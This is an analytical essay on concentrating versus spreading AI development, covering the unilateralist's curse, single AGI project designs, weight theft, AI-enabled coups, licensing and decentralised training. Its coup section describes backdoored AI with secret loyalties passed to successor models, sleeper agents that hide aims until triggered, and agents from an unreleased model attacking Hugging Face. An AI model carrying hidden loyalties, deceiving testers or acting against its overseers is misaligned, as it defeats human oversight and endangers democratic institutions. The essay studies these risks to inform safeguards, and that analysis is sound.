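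If people's errors are independent, a majority vote among five is much safer than leaving the decision to one. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person may decide. This would lift the curse but would not protect the group from the tallest person's errors. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws or holding a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines. The curse is therefore a reason to make dangerous decisions jointly, which many developers could do without merging into one.

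Individuals can also correct for the curse on their own. In the model in *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an actor reasons that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction suggests they saw a problem. Suppose harmful and beneficial papers are equally common, and 15 researchers each judge a paper correctly 75% of the time. If each acts on their own impression, they publish 98.7% of harmful papers. If they all reason as in the model, they publish about 43% of harmful papers but withhold about 18% of beneficial ones. A majority vote gets only 1.7% of either kind wrong. AI companies are unlikely to be as restrained as these researchers, because they also profit from releasing models.

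*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also raised the worry that a norm of conformity would help groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses that survives because no member breaks ranks. For AI, the historical record is reassuring only about mistakes that people can survive and correct.

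### What if anyone could destroy a city?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is another argument for limiting who has dangerous technology. In the Aeon essay *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, he and Matthew van der Merwe compare invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because they are terrible but very hard to make. If people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, no government could have stopped everyone from getting them. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed unless governments achieve extraordinary preventive policing, global governance or both.

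Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 820 people in a world of 8.2 billion. Police who stopped 99% of them in advance would still miss about eight.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that to be safe in general, governments would have to be able to stop individuals and small groups before they acted, and to solve the worst coordination problems between states even when vital national interests tempted some to defect. The Next Web (2019) listed restricting technological development and ensuring that no large population has the usual human variety of motives as two other possible remedies from his work. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He considers it a reason for more surveillance, but one that other considerations could outweigh. In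 *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

If an AI model could guide almost anyone through making a plague, governments could watch every user or control the few developers able to train such a model. Controlling developers would be much less intrusive, which is probably the best argument for concentration. But controlling developers works only while training remains too expensive for most people and nobody publishes or steals the weights.

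### One laboratory for the world

The most ambitious design is a single international laboratory. Several proposals model it on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share costs that none of them wanted to bear alone. A "CERN for AI" would pool money, chips and researchers. But CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, and it publishes its results. A close copy would add a developer without removing any existing ones.

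In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. If the ban held, no developer outside the consortium could make a fatal mistake with such AI.

Member states would still have to agree on what the laboratory could build, and the curse can work in reverse if each of them has a veto. If five governments each have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial model, at least one will block it 22.6% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Majority voting would reduce the problem, but a government might refuse to accept defeat on a question it thought vital to its survival.

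### One national project

One government could set up a single project much sooner than a group of rival states could. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends seven features that could make such a project less dangerous in the United States, but takes no position on whether the country should have one.

| Safety feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
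| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and can dissent anonymously |
| Pause protocols | Any technician can stop a training run, but longer pauses need senior approval |
| Board oversight | Technical experts can refuse permission to train or use a model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance and another estimates the danger |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises |
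| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries keep to an agreement |
| Automated research plan | The project limits the authority of AI systems and how far they speed up its research |

Her sources included semi-structured interviews with people she describes only as experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report how many she interviewed, who they were or what she asked them. The list is therefore one researcher's design, supported by precedents from other industries, and doesn't show how much experts agree.

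The idea of letting any technician stop a training run comes partly from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can halt it by pulling a cord. This could cause many false alarms in an AI project. If 200 technicians each had a 1% chance of stopping a run needlessly, between them they would stop about 87% of runs this way. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the disruption by requiring a written justification within about an hour and more senior approval for a longer stop. The person designated to carry out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

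The board would have much more power. Before each new stage of development, researchers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe enough. The board would then have to approve the step by a supermajority. Congress would give the board legal authority, so project leaders could not simply overrule it. A single project could also apply one set of limits to all American frontier training, without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would ignore them.

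But Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers may not be able to write convincing safety cases for very advanced models by the time they can train them. Following her rules would then delay AGI, possibly for a long time. A government that had started the project to beat China might be tempted to weaken the rules instead, so her design makes concentration safer only if the people in charge are willing to stop.

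### Permission for several companies

A government could also leave frontier development to private companies but require them to get permission, as Amodei's proposed testing law would. Anthropic's earlier version, modelled on aviation safety, would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute and cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only because of these dangers. Companies would also have to meet strict standards for protecting their models' weights.

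Outside testing would reduce the effect of the curse. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, and testers catch 80% of such mistakes. The chance per developer then falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one of the five releases a harmful model is 4.9%, about the same as for a single untested developer. With fifty developers it would be 39.5%, so testing makes a small industry much safer but does not remove the advantage of having few developers. The testers would also have to be good, and if they relied on the same tests as the developers, they would miss many of the same problems.

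Companies already practise a weaker form of control. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at first restricted access to some of their strongest models, including Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The companies themselves choose who gets early access. The main concern with Mythos was hacking. A restricted release can give people who defend banks and power grids time to fix weaknesses before criminals get a similar tool. Amodei considers Mythos proof that AI now has strategic consequences for whole countries.

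This does little about accidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model. The curse also applies to these companies, because each decides for itself. If one of them opens a comparable model to everyone, the others' restraint will have given defenders some time but no lasting protection. Amodei himself worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and he wants checks on both.

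### Would one project be easier to rob?

One objection to a single project is that a thief would need to break into only one place. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a single project could be easier or harder to secure than several. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so rival states might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew very large, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

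One project offers thieves fewer targets than several companies do. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A single project would be the worse choice only if it were more than about four times as vulnerable as each company, which is possible if a determined state directs all its efforts at it. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect better against criminals and weaker states, which may lack the skill to break in, than against China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive to steal from a single project.

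Defenders of a single project can argue that security may already be poor. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major laboratories assume China has probably penetrated them and could take what it wanted. This claim is second-hand, and he does not name the experts. But he explains that better security would slow companies down in the race, which supports the case for a single project with no domestic competitors. Forethought replies that the government could secure several companies itself, or make them meet high standards. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency plan in case weights are stolen, but nobody can recall them afterwards, so either approach needs to prevent theft in advance.

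### Who would notice its mistakes?

The formula for the curse also describes a benefit of having many developers. Suppose one laboratory has overlooked a flaw in a widely used safety method, and each of four rivals has an independent 30% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. If there were only one project, perhaps nobody outside it would have the skill, equipment or motive to look. Forethought notes that competitors scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research partly to look responsible. It also worries that a small group could more easily seize power if there were no rival experts to expose it.

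Defenders would build the checks into the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate teams for audit and for estimating risk, and would let staff appeal if leaders dismissed their concerns. She also recommends that different teams pursue different approaches to alignment, because nobody knows which will work. These measures would preserve some independent judgement, but everyone would still have the same employer, and most would see the same secret information. Forethought similarly objects that a project may suffer no immediate consequence if it drops a rule limiting its power, whereas a company that stops competing loses customers.

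Whether rivals' scrutiny is worth the extra risk depends on the kind of mistake. Other laboratories can find a weakness in a safety method over several months and help correct it, but they can do very little after one developer releases something irreversible.

### How would other countries react?

Combining all Western chips in one project could speed up American development and lengthen the country's lead, giving it more time for a pause later. Forethought doubts this. China might centralise its own efforts in response, perhaps faster. A single project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. If politicians had justified it as the way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause the project at the crucial moment. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans ready in case a nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack the project.

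The defenders' best reply is that China may lack the chips to keep up, in which case the lead would indeed be longer. Some also argue that centralisation is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought answers that if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit.

Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but is very uncertain about this. The disagreement is partly about how large the other dangers are. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at less than 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, perhaps because of the incidents of 2026, would accept more concentration of power if it clearly made AI safer. Forethought is not convinced that it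 would, because it expects a single project to intensify the race with China and thinks regulation could control much of the competition between Western companies.

Forethought also thinks how well a government designs and runs the system matters more than whether it has one project or several. It suggests a compromise in which a central project trains and tests the basic models, then shares slightly less advanced ones with private companies, which adapt them and compete to sell them. Another option is to keep several developers but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model. This would preserve more outside expertise, because rival laboratories would still train their own models and could tell when the central body had made a mistake.

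## Does spreading AI widely protect against the abuse of power?

Forethought's main worry about a single Western AI project is that it would put too much power in too few hands. Many people who want AI spread widely care more about preventing this than about innovation or lower prices. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner would also be more useful to a tyrant.

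### How AI could make a coup easier

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and enough people to work to fund the government. Any of these groups can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing all of these people's jobs.

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that replaced those soldiers would obey whomever their designers had chosen. A general strike against a coup leader who had taken power would also achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

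Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. One is an AI workforce that openly answers to a single person. A president could ask for military robots that put presidential orders first, which might sound like an ordinary chain of command. If the president later sent them to occupy the legislature, no officer would be in a position to refuse. Designers could train the robots to reject illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal.

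AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI systems, and tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Later, the armed forces buy drones that run on a descendant of the model. The drones pass every security test and work normally until the executive tells them to seize power. Researchers have already built simple models, known as sleeper agents, that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the deception in such models was still basic and easy to discover.

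The remaining condition is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would be dangerous even if the government's own AI had no loyalty problem. A president could restrict the best hacking systems to a few officials, on the reasonable ground that terrorists should not have them. Those officials could then use the systems to disable some of the army's robots and take over the rest. The restricted releases of 2026 are a very mild form of exclusive access, because the companies shared those models with outside organisations.

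All three conditions require AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Davidson and colleagues assess the opportunity to seize power and make no claim about how many leaders would want to, so their argument is not a forecast. Some of these conditions are closer to being met than they were. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that outsiders had never seen.

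### What would make a coup harder?

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules, technical safeguards and a wider distribution of power. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. No single person would control enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies would buy systems from several developers so that a flaw in one developer's models could not affect every system. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the training data and code as well as in the finished model. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights to detect later tampering. These measures would have to apply to senior executives, who are the most likely to misuse the systems.

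A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that removing them would be difficult and conspicuous, and that many potential usurpers would act only if an easy opportunity arose. This seems right about opportunists, but the safeguards offer less protection against someone who has planned a coup from the start.

They recommend giving different groups access to different AI capabilities. Developers should usually give the public AI that can offer strategic advice and do general intellectual work, because these capabilities are less dangerous when many people have them. Hacking systems should go first to those who protect critical infrastructure. Employees and auditors should have access to AI that does AI research, and several government bodies should oversee any AI that designs weapons. Sharing a dangerous capability with a few parties that can watch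 one another avoids most of the danger of a monopoly without handing the capability to terrorists.

### The case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning education group fast.ai, wants AI spread much more widely. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to a proposal to license frontier developers, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. His argument has four steps:

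1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen.
2. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot.
3. People inside the company still have the full model, which they can study, alter and use to build better ones.
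4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this small group could become more powerful than any state, and others would steal or fight to get what it has.

Howard would let people share models but regulate how they use them. Courts would hold people liable for harm, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. If criminals could use a DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would have governments secure the printers instead of restricting every computer. He argues that most people are not malicious, so society is safer if its security experts and biologists also have the best AI.

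He argues in his essay that secrecy is hopeless because thieves can easily copy weights, and also that licensing would concentrate power. These claims seem to contradict each other, since power would not stay concentrated for long if everyone could get a copy. He answers that copies would reach rich companies, governments and criminals, while ordinary people would obey the law and go without. That is plausible if security is poor, but with good security the danger would be a lasting monopoly.

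Howard's distinction between developing a model and using it is weaker. He writes that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so a law covering only products sold to the public would not have applied to them. A follow-up essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), draws a better distinction between release, which means giving the weights and code to someone else, and deployment, which means running the model as part of a system, something a company can do internally. Regulating deployment in this sense would have covered OpenAI's test without restricting anyone's right to share weights.

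Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, distrusts control from above and puts more trust in competition. On this view, rival firms keep taking power from one another faster than any legislature could redistribute it.

Competition does not always have this effect. Howard himself describes how a company with the full model can build its successor faster, attract more users and collect more data. Davidson and colleagues note that frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly, because it costs a lot to develop and little to supply to each extra customer. In 2023 Howard thought a newcomer could join the leaders for about $100 million, but Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Openness would slow this concentration by letting rivals build on the leader's work, but the leader has good reason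 not to allow it.

### Access, ownership and authority

Howard wants people to have the models themselves, whereas many of the remedies for coups give people a say over how others use them. "Spreading AI" can mean at least three things.

| What people share | What they can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a service | Use the AI for their own purposes | The owner can alter it, charge more or cut them off |
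| Ownership of models and chips | Run, inspect and alter their own copy | Someone with more chips can do much more with the same model |
| Authority over decisions | Approve, refuse or reverse what powerful users do | Leaders can ignore or take over the institution that gives them this authority |

Suppose a city uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit. If the city rents the system, the supplier can change how it works without asking. If the city runs its own copy, the supplier loses that power, but the residents do not gain it, and the mayor may have more power over them than before. The residents gain authority only if they can appeal to a court, vote the mayor out or see how the system reaches its decisions.

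Spreading access to AI protects people against being left behind, but not against an owner who has built a hidden loyalty into the system. Spreading ownership lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties, although they may also need the training data. Only spreading authority directly prevents the president in the earlier example from giving orders alone.

### The same model with a thousand times the compute

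Equal ownership of a model can leave power very unequal, because owners with more computing power can run more copies of it. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10^23 calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each doing the work of a human expert.

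Suppose two parties have the same AI model, but one has a thousand times the compute. Both want to search 100 million computer files for security flaws. Each copy of the model needs 10^15 calculations a second and takes a day to check one file.

| | Smaller party | Larger party |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10^20 | 10^23 |
| Copies running at once | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Time to check every file | 2 years 9 months | 1 day |

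The larger party could find and exploit a flaw years before the smaller one knew about it. Even the smaller party has more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and somebody with only one could not quite run a single copy of the AI.

A party with a thousand times the compute would not necessarily have a thousand times the power, because not all work is as easy to divide among many copies of a model as checking files. If results grew only with the square root of the number of copies, the larger party would achieve about 32 times as much. Extra copies would not speed up a court case or an election. But the larger party could use its spare compute to train a better model, so the two parties' models would not stay equal for long.

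A thousand smaller parties could match the larger one by working together. If only a hundred joined in, they would have a tenth of its compute, and they might waste much of that by checking the same files. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Plotters often do this by making their success look inevitable. So spreading AI among many weak holders protects them only if they can find out what is happening and agree to resist. Still, a thousand capable but disorganised opponents would be a greater obstacle to a usurper than none.

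### How likely do experts think this is?

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, a survey with several anonymous rounds. In each of the three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw what the others had said and could change their earlier ratings. This lets people learn from one another without deferring to the most famous. The experts rated severity only for risks in areas they knew about, but all could choose their top three concerns from the whole list.

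*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from the centralisation of power by 2030 at 18% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%) if governments and companies add no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate falls to 11%. Power centralisation was among the top three concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

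The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy. Losing $100 billion is far less serious than losing an elected government. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. They left the safeguards vague, so experts may have imagined very different laws.

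The study does not settle whether power should be spread or supervised, because nobody asked the experts to compare the two. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. This is a problem when the risk is too much concentrated power, because these are the organisations most likely to hold it.

### Losing influence without a coup

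One expert in the study called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues connect this persistence to an argument known as gradual disempowerment. People can influence economies, states and cultures because these have needed human work, thought and consent. Strikes, consumer choices and perhaps even votes may count for less if AI replaces each of these human contributions.

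If people do all the work in a country and half of them go on strike, output falls by half and the government has to listen. If AI does 95% of the work, the same strike reduces output by 2.5%. A government that could tax AI companies instead of workers would also have less reason to keep workers satisfied. Davidson and colleagues compare this with the resource curse, in which governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue tend to become less accountable to their citizens.

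Spreading ownership would not necessarily prevent this. Even if every citizen owned an equal share of the AI companies, each company could still replace its workers to keep up with competitors, and each citizen could let an AI vote their shares because it makes better investments. Everyone might be rich, but people would no longer make many of the decisions. Grey and Segerie observe that systemic risks of this kind can arise without any single AI system misbehaving. The dividends would also depend on courts and police continuing to enforce citizens' rights, even though the state no longer needed citizens' work.

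Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in most democracies because they vote and organise. This suggests that people can keep power without being economically necessary. But retired people live in states that still depend on younger workers and soldiers, many of whom expect to retire themselves. No country has yet tested whether elections would still constrain a state that needed hardly any workers or soldiers.

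Two British cases illustrate how much influence people have kept so far. In 2020 the government cancelled exams and set school-leavers' grades with a formula, which marked down many students from disadvantaged schools. Public anger forced the government to abandon the formula. According to Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, an automated system later wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud. Critics got parts of it paused, but its underlying logic remained in use. The students were numerous, had all received their grades at once and could see what had happened to them, whereas people whose claims are flagged one at a time are much less able to organise.

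### Checking power without spreading the technology

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a constitutional approach to these problems. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They say that others already have to adapt to these systems' decisions, but do not claim that the systems are conscious. Each actor can have economic, physical or legal power, control over information, or influence over how the public interprets it. They argue that policy should ensure the other actors can check any actor that gains too much power.

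Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues model their proposal for AI on James Madison's part in designing the American constitution. Thomas Jefferson wanted power dispersed to protect liberty, and Alexander Hamilton wanted a strong centre to keep the country together. Madison's design set several centres of power against one another. Under the AI proposal, a government might centralise some decisions when capabilities advance dangerously fast, and return them when the rules become too rigid. Measures such as market concentration could indicate when to act, and emergency powers would expire automatically.

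Treating AI as a separate actor could be misleading in the cases that matter most. If a company's systems are secretly loyal to its chief executive, they add to the company's power instead of checking it. The plan's designers acknowledge that it also assumes a working liberal democracy. A leader who controls the emergency powers may find a reason to renew them, so someone else needs to decide when they end.

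Dividing authority is the most direct protection against a coup. Suppose an order to use military AI inside the country needs three officers' approval, and each would independently approve an unlawful order one time in ten. All three would approve it one time in a thousand. But if the president had chosen all three for their loyalty, requiring three signatures would add very little protection. The officers therefore need to owe their positions to different institutions, such as the legislature and the courts.

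Licensing divides authority between developers and a regulator, but it can also protect the developers from competitors. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", though the plan he published in November 2026 gave governments no specific role. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes a licence as inherently anti-competitive. Howard fears that the board issuing licences could become the most powerful group in the world. This seems exaggerated, since a board that can only refuse permission would have no powerful AI of its own to use. Regulatory capture is a more realistic danger, because a board that depended on a few large companies for its expertise might refuse licences to their rivals.

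Competition law can restrain companies without giving anyone else their models. Authorities can block mergers and stop a dominant company from shutting out its competitors. But they usually act slowly. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court did not rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024. A developer whose AI was improving itself could gain an enormous lead in that time. Competition law also does not protect against a government that misuses its own AI.

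Public compute would narrow the gap in resources by having a government buy chips and let universities, small companies and independent auditors use them. In the example above, a tenfold increase in the smaller party's compute would reduce the larger party's advantage from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. The smaller party still couldn't match the leader, but it could have enough compute to test the leader's models for hidden loyalties. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* recommends that academics, companies and non-profits all take part in developing and evaluating the best models. They would need secure rights to use the public chips, because otherwise the government could silence its critics by withdrawing their access.

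## Can powerful AI be built outside a few large companies?

Public chips might let outsiders test the leading models, but building a rival takes far more computing power. People outside the large companies can already run and adapt good models, and some groups have trained new ones together over the internet. None of these groups has come close to training a frontier model, and most still depend on large companies for chips, storage or a model to start from.

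### Who controls each layer?

Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier. Its gross margin was about 75%, so goods it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to supply. A margin that high suggests customers have few good alternatives, although AMD sells competing chips and Google designs its own with Broadcom.

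According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses, whose purchases had almost tripled in a year. These figures overstate how widely control is spreading, because some of the smaller cloud companies rent their chips to the large AI developers.

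Four companies dominate spending on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their plans for capital spending in 2026.

| Company | Planned spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI, but most of the latest quarter's went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The spending strains even these companies' finances. Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027.

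No single site holds much of the world's AI computing power. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the total stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. One of the largest sites, which Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Computing power is concentrated because a few companies own or rent many such sites, and those companies also train the frontier models.

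Nvidia may soon also own the main platform for sharing open models. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. At the time of the agreement, more than 18 million people used Hugging Face and had shared at least 3 million models on it, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may not lead to any action, and Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips.

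If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could favour its own chips in small ways, for example by making models easier to run on them. But it could not take back models that people have already downloaded, and developers could publish new ones elsewhere. Ownership would therefore give Nvidia much less power than its position in the chip market does.

### Why does size help?

Davidson and colleagues noted that frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly because training is a fixed cost that a company can spread over all its customers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, lasts a year before a better one replaces it, and costs $2 a month per customer to run.

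| Customers | Training cost per customer per month | Total cost per customer per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $83.33 | $85.33 |
| 10 million | $8.33 | $10.33 |
| 100 million | $0.83 | $2.83 |

A company with a million customers cannot match the price of one with a hundred million unless investors cover its losses. The larger company also has the advantages Howard described, a head start on the next model and more data from users. In their editorial *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about data. They do not measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible because a company with more users sees more of the cases in which its model fails.

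Open-weight models weaken this advantage. A startup that begins with a published model avoids most of the fixed cost and pays only to adapt and run it. How well it can compete then depends on how good the published models are.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score on that index. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

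These figures could be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, so an open-weight model might match a closed one on the index but still be worse at unfamiliar work. Comparisons of published models also leave out models that companies use only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Even a short lag can matter when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, a model four months behind could complete tasks only half as long. A company with a better hacking model could find flaws in other people's software before those people had a comparable tool. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow.

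Established companies train most of the best open-weight models, so a short lag does not show that outsiders can build strong models themselves. Chinese laboratories' models now top the download charts, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of decentralised training. If those laboratories stopped releasing models, users would keep the old ones but would need someone else to train new ones.

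### How does training over the internet work?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that training normally happens in one place because the chips have to share every small change to the weights, often several times a second. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, says in *Decentralized Training Looms* that internet connections are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre.

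A model with 10 billion parameters, or weights, takes up 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits) at two bytes per parameter. A site with a one-gigabit-per-second connection therefore needs 160 seconds to send a full set of changes. We assume that each training step takes ten seconds of computing, and we ignore the time needed to receive the other sites' changes.

| Sites exchange changes | Computing before each exchange | Sending | Time the chips spend waiting |
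|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 94% |
| After every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 160 seconds | 3% |

Exchanging changes less often therefore makes the training practical, provided that the model still learns well. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed a method for doing this at Google DeepMind:

1. Every site receives a copy of the same model and its own share of the training data.
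2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved from where they started.
4. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model, and the process repeats.

If a weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.50, the average is 0.53. DiLoCo also applies momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the next update, because this worked better than plain averaging.

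Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters. Exchanging changes every 500 steps gave a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of computation. When they waited 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. But their largest model had 400 million parameters, about a twenty-fifth of the size of the model in the example above.

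Later results were less favourable. Using figures from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If efficiency kept falling at that rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

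Sites can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters whose contributors divided their changes to the parameters into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. Each site stored the changes it had not sent and added them to later rounds, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. On a one-gigabit connection, the compression cuts the time to send one set of changes from 38 minutes to about 16 seconds.

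Both methods require every site to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out ordinary home computers for large models. Pluralis divides the model among machines, so none has to hold all of it. The machines then have to send one another intermediate results, but this burden shrinks relative to the computation as models grow, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the data to send while quadrupling the computation. Fair Observer reported that in June 2026 Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of different processors, including gaming hardware.

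### How good are the models trained this way?
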